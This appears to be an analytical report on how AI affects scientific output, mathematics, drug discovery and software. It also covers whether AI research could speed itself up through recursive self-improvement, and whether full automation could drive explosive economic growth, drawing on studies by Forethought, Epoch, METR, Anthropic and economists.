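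Epoch's test probably understates what the models can do, because writing a Lean proof can take more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

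### What scientists produce

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on output in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

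These comparisons are between scientists who chose to use AI and those who did not. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may adopt new methods sooner and would have published more anyway, so the threefold gap is not an estimate of what AI would do for a typical scientist. Much of the data also predates chatbots, and "AI" in it often means a program that classifies images or fits a model to measurements.

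In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots more directly, by detecting AI-written text in preprints and tracking authors' output before and after they seemed to adopt the tools. Output rose by about a third among authors on arXiv, the main repository for physics and computer science, and by more than half on two repositories for biology and social science. These increases are far below threefold, and probably closer to the effect of the tool itself. But part of the gain is faster writing, which was never the slowest part of most research. The researchers also found that polished prose was no longer a sign of good work, so referees have more papers to judge and can't use the quality of the writing as a guide.

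In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper, by a then doctoral student at MIT, had seemed to provide much better evidence, and leading economists had praised it. It reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Random order would have kept ambitious early adopters from skewing the comparison, and the figures covered most of the steps from discovery to product.

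No study of the same design has replaced the paper, and its 44% figure has no evidence behind it. The paper's numbers were quite modest and fell at each step from material to product, which may be why they seemed credible.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could produce research without a scientist in charge. They gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. The sample is very small, and authors may judge work on their own questions harshly. Still, we would expect this combination of competent engineering and poor research if judgement is now scarcer than labour.

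### Whether fields advance faster

The number of papers a field publishes doesn't measure its progress, and Hao and colleagues found signs that AI may make the two diverge. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and 22% less engagement between scientists, as judged by how later papers built on one another. This is probably because AI works best where data is plentiful, so researchers crowd into those areas. A narrower field can still move quickly if those are the right topics, but it risks having nobody working on whatever comes next.

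Mathematics allows a crude measurement. Bloom's website lists 1,217 Erdős problems, and by September 2026 mathematicians had solved 565, with some late help from AI. That is about six a year since Erdős began posing problems in the 1930s. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch's list, all open in August 2026, had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's release. Seventeen hard problems in under three months is more than ten times the old pace.

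That comparison makes AI look better in one way, because a new model tried a backlog of old problems all at once and may have already solved the ones it could, so the next three months could yield far fewer. But the 68 were harder than the typical problem solved earlier, which makes the jump more impressive.

Proof checking has also sped up. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By 9 November, its researchers said the same job took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

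Human understanding has not kept up with AI's proofs. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that one of OpenAI's October results had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, made much the same point about the Riemann proof. This matters less to an engineer, who can use a theorem without following its proof, than to a mathematician, who usually wants the ideas in the proof because they lead to the next theorem. Mathematicians would be unable to build on ideas that only machines could understand.

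### From results to use

Software is the easiest field in which to trace AI's effects through to users, because programmers leave records of what they write and publish. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

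Some of the gain is probably lost in testing, review and deciding what to build, which still take people's time. Slow programming is a less likely explanation for the missing downloads. Users have limited attention, and the extra programs may be ones that few people wanted. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, though, because a program a company writes for its own use may save a lot of money and have no downloads.

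Drugs take much longer to reach users, but they are tested more strictly. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each stage of testing by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, against a historical rate of roughly 40 to 65%. In phase 2, which first seriously tests whether a drug benefits patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. AI seems to have helped chemists make safer, better-behaved molecules, but it has not yet been shown to help them choose which biological process to target. If success rates in later phases stayed the same, the phase 1 improvement would at most roughly double the share of candidates that are approved.

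Later results are consistent with this. In 2025 Xu, Ren and colleagues published a phase 2a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect or none. Also in 2025, Recursion, which also relies heavily on AI, dropped its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

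Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the furthest along of the drugs designed with help from AI. Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large studies that regulators rely on. Its designers used physics simulations and machine learning, and people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. It also acts on a target that researchers had already identified.

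### What this implies for a tenfold speed-up

Modest gains before AI matches human research effort don't refute the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. But they are evidence about how much progress extra research effort produces, which MacAskill and Moorhouse model as rising with effort to the power of 0.75.

In the software figures, activity 2.8 times as high went with 1.3 times as many releases, so releases grew roughly as activity to the power of 0.25. At that rate, ten times as many releases would take about 10,000 times the activity, and no amount of activity would be enough to raise downloads tenfold. This is only an illustration, because the 180% increase in activity is the top of a range and writing software is not the same as research. But it shows how much depends on the steps that AI doesn't yet do. If AI took over reviewing and choosing projects as well as writing code,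 the power could rise a good deal, unless the real limit is what users want.

In mathematics, the evidence is consistent with a tenfold speed-up if progress is measured by theorems proved and the results of autumn 2026 were not a one-off. In other fields, it is consistent with scientists producing a third to a half more, but there is no clear sign that whole fields are advancing faster. Evidence from medicine will take longer to arrive, because a molecule designed by a 2026 model would normally finish phase 3 trials in the 2030s. Drug discovery could therefore be speeding up now without yet increasing the number of medicines available to patients.

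## When AI research speeds itself up

AI research is the one field in which faster progress could speed up all the others. A better AI model can help build its successor far more than a better drug can help chemists find the next one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed in their conservative forecast that AI would not accelerate its own improvement. If it did, the other projected outcomes would probably arrive sooner, and whoever led in AI might pull further ahead.

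The AI research feedback loop works through software. Researchers look for algorithms and training methods that get more ability out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. If the improved model can itself do research, the company has more research effort for the next improvement without hiring anyone.

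Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much the term covers. Some apply it to any AI that helps its developers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it means an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company says "We are not there yet".

### When the loop accelerates

A feedback loop doesn't have to produce acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, expresses the condition for acceleration using *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

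Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of the software's performance takes six months. Each doubling in performance then doubles the amount of research done each month.

If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple before performance doubles. Each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, but the workforce is only twice as large, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, total research has to grow by only 41% for performance to double. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 71% of the time the previous one took.

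| Software performance (start = 1) | Months for this doubling if *r* = 0.5 | Months for this doubling if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 24 | 3 |
| 16 | 48 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 96 | 1.5 |
| Total | 186 | 17 |

In the accelerating run, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total would stay under 21 months no matter how many doublings there were. Economists call the date when such an equation reaches infinity a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, and Forethought expects *r* to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though a lot could change before then.

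A lead could also widen under the same numbers. A rival that follows the leader's path six months behind, and can't copy its work, is at 1 when the leader reaches 2. In the accelerating run, the rival is at only about 4.5 when the leader reaches 32, so a twofold gap has become a sevenfold one. In the run that fizzles, the gap shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

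### Forethought's three loops

AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips and, with capable enough robots, building more chips. Forethought considers each of these feedback loops on the assumption that AI has already automated the work involved.

| Loop | Estimated *r* | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
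| Software | About 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Securely above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The software estimate starts from records of how research made programs more efficient. These give an *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation) and 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. Forethought adjusts upwards because better AI software can do things that no earlier software could, and downwards because experiments need computing power. It cites one estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and another range of 0.5 to 2. The two runs above take their values from the second range. With an *r* of 1.2, software would improve 32-fold in about two years. The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology in general imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

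Past data suggest an *r* of about 5 for chip technology, counting all the inputs to chip research. Forethought cuts this to 3 because people's thinking is only one of those inputs, doubles it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. An estimate of 4 seems too high for odds of only 65%. The odds are probably this low partly because many experts think current chip technology is nearing its physical limits, in which case past returns would be a poor guide.

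The argument is simplest for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already gives an *r* of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, though innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

When loops run together, their *r* values add. If software and chip technology each had an *r* of 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would. Even so, Forethought puts the combined odds for the first two loops at 75%, lower than the chance of about 83% that at least one would accelerate if they were independent. The estimate is lower because all the loops would slow down if extra intelligence turned out to help research very little.

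These percentages are judgements rather than the output of a model. They also leave out regulation and other human constraints, so the chance of acceleration in practice is lower.

### Sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, new ideas get harder to find in every research sector, but progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns.

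The condition can be written as a grid of numbers, each giving the percentage by which yearly progress in one sector rises when technology in another improves by 1%. Growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of these effects, is above 1.

In an invented case with two sectors, a 1% improvement in a sector's own technology raises its yearly progress by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in the other sector's technology adds another 0.5%. If both technologies improve by 1%, yearly progress in each sector rises by 1.1%, more than the technology itself improved, so growth accelerates. If the 0.5% were 0.3%, progress would rise by only 0.9% and growth would slow. Davidson and colleagues' result therefore depends on both the links between sectors and what happens inside AI companies.

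In one simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI has automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

The simulation's result depends heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated, and the simulation gives no reason to think that anyone will achieve this. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their old pace, then by Amdahl's Law software research could go at most 20 times faster.

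The 5% makes the rest of the economy part of the feedback loop, even if it sounds small. People would also have to keep investing the extra output in research, and the relationship between effort and progress would have to hold at levels of effort far beyond those in the data. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, though a sceptic could accept the mathematics and doubt that automation will advance that fast.

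### Whether chips would hold research back

The best-known objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that AI research also needs chips, because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments.

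How much limited computing power would hold back AI research depends on how easily thinking can replace it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally important and the number of chips stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1, a millionfold increase in thinking raises total research effort a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking can only double it.

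*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reaches two conflicting estimates because it measures the four firms' computing power in two ways. The first measure is the number of raw calculations. By this measure, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and the firms bought far more of it, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. The second is the number of experiments the firms could run near the size of the latest models. By this measure, computing power became more expensive as models grew, yet the firms kept buying it, which implies an elasticity of about zero.

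The disagreement is largely about whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model. If it can, AI researchers could run many small tests, choose them carefully and save the chips for the best ideas. If it can't, more efficient algorithms don't help much either. They let the same chips do more, but the latest model improves just as quickly, and experiments have to keep up with it.

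One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithmic efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, a company with a very good idea might still have to wait until it had enough chips to use it. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

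The supply of chips isn't fixed, because more capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual firms. This answers the claim that chips would stop the loop, but it also means the loop would no longer run on software alone. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. If training a model had two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI could improve only one of them, the total computing power needed could never fall by more than half. Something similar has happened with programming at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

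### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the third quantity is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

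The estimate of the middle quantity is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

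Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the product only 0.14 to 0.28. Both surveys rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which may be inaccurate.

The first quantity could also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. Combined with the fourfold productivity figure, that would raise the product to about 1.2. This result requires two generous numbers, but neither is absurd. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

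To judge whether AI improvements will compound, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the self-improvement loop with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Measuring the speed of AI progress would not be enough, because improvements can begin to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast for other reasons.

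### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

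Anthropic derived these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. In its risk report from August, the month of the 26% figure, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

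Anthropic then invited METR to check that claim. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal test scores and training data. Its best estimate, published in November, was that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

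Taken literally, those figures mean that AI assistance made progress about 1.6 times faster. This is below the twofold speed-up by which Anthropic has said it should have stronger safeguards in place, though the range of uncertainty extends well past two. It is also much less than the fourfold gain the company's engineers reported. Some of the difference is expected, since an engineer who writes code four times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

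Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, including the evidence that METR found most convincing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared about two weeks before the company's planned share listing. A finding that its AI builds better AI could appeal to investors, but it would also bring Anthropic closer to the point at which it has promised to take costly precautions.

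Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's test scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. A useful new set of tools could cause a single speedup like this, whereas a self-sustaining loop would make the scores keep rising faster. A year of models is too little data to tell which is happening. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys experiments with systems that modify themselves and finds that some get better at making later changes, but only in limited settings and without reliable acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. It also notes that nearly all the evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes from what companies choose to release.

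METR's estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up first on such tasks, including software, games and mathematics, than across AI's abilities generally. AI could then become extremely good at improving its own algorithms and still be mediocre at running a hospital or a building site. Economic growth would speed up much less than AI research, unless the narrow gains led to methods that let AI learn unfamiliar work quickly.

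## A break in economic growth: the argument from full automation

The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7% a year. Some economists and AI forecasters think AI could make it grow roughly ten times as fast. Rapid AI research might not be enough for this by itself, so the argument for a break in growth usually starts from full automation, in which machines can do all the work people do now, including physical work.

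### What counts as explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but measures growth from the highest output of any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, such as a world that loses half its output in a disaster and then grows by 41% a year to regain it in two years.

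A growth regime change, by contrast, has to last but can involve much slower growth. The industrial revolution was a regime change, but growth settled at a few per cent a year, which is not explosive. A single year of 30% growth would be explosive without being a regime change.

Automation could also raise output once, after which growth would return to its earlier rate. If it made the economy 100 times larger over ten years, growth would average 58% a year, far above the threshold, but growth would average less than 10% if the same increase took 50 years.

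China's economy grew by around 10% a year for decades, a rate that multiplies output 17-fold in 30 years, and by around 15% at its fastest. This was catch-up growth, in which companies adopt machines and methods that richer countries have already developed, and it slows as a country runs out of things to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu still find the record encouraging, because growth of 30% a year is only twice the fastest pace that China managed. But the world as a whole can't buy equipment and designs from abroad, as China could.

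### Growth over the very long run

The historical argument is that growth has sped up enormously before and could do so again. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth. When people lived by hunting, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to 909 years and industry to 6.3. Growth in each later period was more than 100 times faster than in the one before, and a fourth period that continued the pattern would double output about every two weeks. Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a jump of this kind within a century.

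Even that may be generous, since the pattern consists of two transitions. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as the earlier ones, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson explained this by saying that the shift to industry was still under way in 2000, but output then took another 19 years to double. His alternative version, with four modes, gives industry a more realistic doubling time of 15 years and puts the next mode's doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

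Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaces the separate modes with one continuous process. In his data, world output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He models growth as random but faster on average in a larger economy, with each doubling of output raising the growth rate by about 46%. In the model, doubling times shrink so quickly that output reaches infinity at a finite date, as software performance would in the accelerating version of the AI research loop. The median estimate of that date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports the same median.

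Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it could shoot up or collapse, but he doesn't expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources that growth can use up, his simulated economy explodes and then crashes.

The model fits the whole series well but underestimates how sudden the industrial revolution was and how steady growth has been recently. Roodman fitted it to the data up to each date and simulated what would come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts.

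The early data are also very weak. Nobody measured output for most of history, so researchers estimate how many people were alive and assume that most lived near subsistence, at around $400 a year. The most widely used population figures come from historians who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) challenged the idea that growth accelerated smoothly, suggesting that growth within each era might have been irregular, under a rough upper limit. Commenting on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over.

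A more serious objection, based on better data, is that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. Davidson's explanation is that for most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke around 1900 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then, the number of researchers has grown slowly, roughly offsetting the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

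If this is right, growth could accelerate again after its long steady period if higher output once again produced more workers, and AI workers could make that possible. But Davidson's account was built to fit trends economists already knew, and others emphasise institutions such as property rights. If institutions mattered most, adding workers would speed up growth less.

### From automated work to faster growth

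The theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on ancient data, starts from a difference between labour and capital (machines, buildings and computers). A company can use its profits to buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers. Machines today also need people to operate them, so a tenth lorry adds little to a firm with one driver. When capital grows faster than the workforce, each addition to it raises output by less, and economic growth falls back to a pace set by population growth and technological progress.

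Now suppose that AI and robots could do every job, including building and repairing more AI and robots. Twice as many machines could then do twice as much work, and part of what they made would be more machines. Trammell and Korinek show that growth in this simple case depends on three quantities:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation

The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by a year's output, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table is illustrative and assumes 5% depreciation.

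| Capital-output ratio | Growth if 20% is reinvested | Growth if 60% is reinvested | Growth if 100% is reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 15% | 28% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 115% | 195% |

The United States has a capital-output ratio of about 2.4 today, so the top row is the closest to present conditions. Its first figure, 1.7%, is no faster than ordinary growth. At first, full automation changes only the effect of saving more. If a country today raised reinvestment from 20% to 60%, it would grow quickly for a while, but its ratio would climb from 3 to 9 and growth would return to 1.7%. In the automated economy, the ratio would stay at 3 and growth at 15%.

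With a capital-to-output ratio of 3, even reinvesting all output would not bring 30% growth, and it would leave people nothing to consume. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that produce much more per dollar of investment than capital does now, as a cheap machine that did a person's job would.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, in a model with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output reinvested. If *s* is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about the same, assuming that the software is as efficient as the brain.

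So the calculation only just works, and it is sensitive to the cost of a machine worker. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power makes that worker ten times as expensive, and the economy would then have to reinvest everything it produces. Giving every machine worker a robot body, at the $100,000 price of an industrial welding robot, would raise the share that must be reinvested to about 83%. But many jobs don't need a body, and the price of computing power has been halving roughly every 2.5 years. At that pace, a tenfold increase in cost would be offset in a little over eight years.

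### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. If the machines also became better at making machines, growth would accelerate; for example, the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

Automating research alone may do much less. New ideas would make each worker more productive, but the economy would still need human workers and could not produce more of them. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that growth in output per worker would rise from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With population growing 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

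Those are long-run rates. Growth could be far higher for a time while the computing power used for research increased rapidly, so the result can be consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. But they put ten times the normal pace of technological progress at 12.5% a year, well short of 30%. Research alone could still produce explosive growth if ideas got harder to find more slowly than they do now, which may be true of software and chips. Automated researchers might also work out how to automate production, which could be their most important contribution to economic growth.

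If machines did both kinds of work, more output would fund more research, which would make the machines more productive. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling the number of machines raised output at least 1.6-fold.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts like these are highly sensitive to one assumption in the simple formula, that twice the capital always gives twice the output. If the output is even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth settles at an ordinary, finite rate.

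The mathematics is correct, but a finite growth rate can still be very high. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, which is more than they earn today, and technology improves at a fixed rate. Under full automation, long-run growth would be 20 times that rate, compared with about 1.5 times now. If technology improved by 1.25% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 25% a year.

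"Eventually" could mean a long time, however. If the capital-output ratio starts at 3 and 20% of output is reinvested, the same equations give growth of about 3% a year at first, rising to 10% only after nearly 80 years. Full automation would therefore cause a quick break in growth only if machine workers were also cheap or technology improved faster as the economy grew.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for explosive growth: machines that do research create the accelerating loop described above, the stock of machine workers could grow very fast even without new technology, and rapid automation could cause a large one-time rise in output. They then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

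| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Many countries would have to give up huge gains for decades |
| Land, energy or slow construction limits output | Unlikely | The world has a lot of unused room |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | Automating the last tasks would add the most |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
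| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors were small |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More machine workers would raise output anyway |
| People prefer human work | Very unlikely | The preference would have to cover too much of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits growth | Very unlikely | The limits are far away |

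Erdil and Besiroglu's case on regulation relies partly on England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans. This is good evidence that a technology is hard to contain, but England never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines. A country that required doctors and judges to be human, by contrast, would be restricting its own use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than nuclear power, which regulation restrained. Both comparisons seem plausible, since a government might rush to build military AI and still keep AI out of its hospitals.

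Land and energy would allow explosive growth, but not for very long. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow in step with output, an economy growing by 30% a year would cover all the habitable land, including farms and forests, in 16 years. The world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the ground, so energy use could grow at the same rate for about 32 years before reaching that limit. Using land or energy more efficiently would extend these periods.

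People already prefer human work in chess, where computers play better but audiences still pay to watch humans. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5 to 10% of tasks may be like this. Even if the share were 25%, and other goods were poor substitutes, they calculate that output could rise at least eightfold. That would count as explosive growth if it happened within about eight years. The calculation also shows how much a few tasks that machines can't take over might hold growth back.

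Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They reject all nine objections, but several objections that are each unlikely to succeed can still leave a large chance that at least one does. If we take "unlikely" to mean 15% and "very unlikely" to mean 5%, and treat the objections as independent, the chance that none succeeds is only 36%. They are probably not independent, because an AI good enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, and this raises the figure. The models may also fail at growth rates that no economist has observed.

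### What GDP could miss

Even if output exploded, gross domestic product might not show it. Statisticians can be slow to include new products, as they were with electric cars, and they leave out most of the value of free services. These errors have been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

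A larger discrepancy could arise even if statisticians made no mistakes, because GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. Suppose a country devotes 5% of its spending to computing, and its computing output rises tenfold in a year. This would add about 12% to GDP. If computing then became so cheap that it took only 0.5% of spending, another tenfold rise would add just over 1%.

GDP could therefore grow modestly even while production of chips, energy or weapons exploded, if people spent most of their money on things machines had not made cheaper. Someone worried about military power would care more about the number of weapons than about GDP. Statisticians would also have to decide whose consumption to count. Roodman suggests that a century from now, economic accounts might include the welfare of artificial minds.

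Data up to 2025 showed little sign of a break. Trammell and Korinek report that growth was not rising, that computing equipment's share of capital was not increasing rapidly, and that capital still needed labour to be productive. But if AI companies automate research first, there may be very little sign of a break in the statistics before it happens.

### Wages and labour's share of income

Full automation would almost certainly shrink the share of income that goes to workers. Suppose wages are two-thirds of all income, and machines' output grows by 30% a year while people's output stays the same. Labour's share would fall to about 13% after ten years and 1% after twenty. Workers would still earn as much as before, because the economy would by then be 64 times as large.

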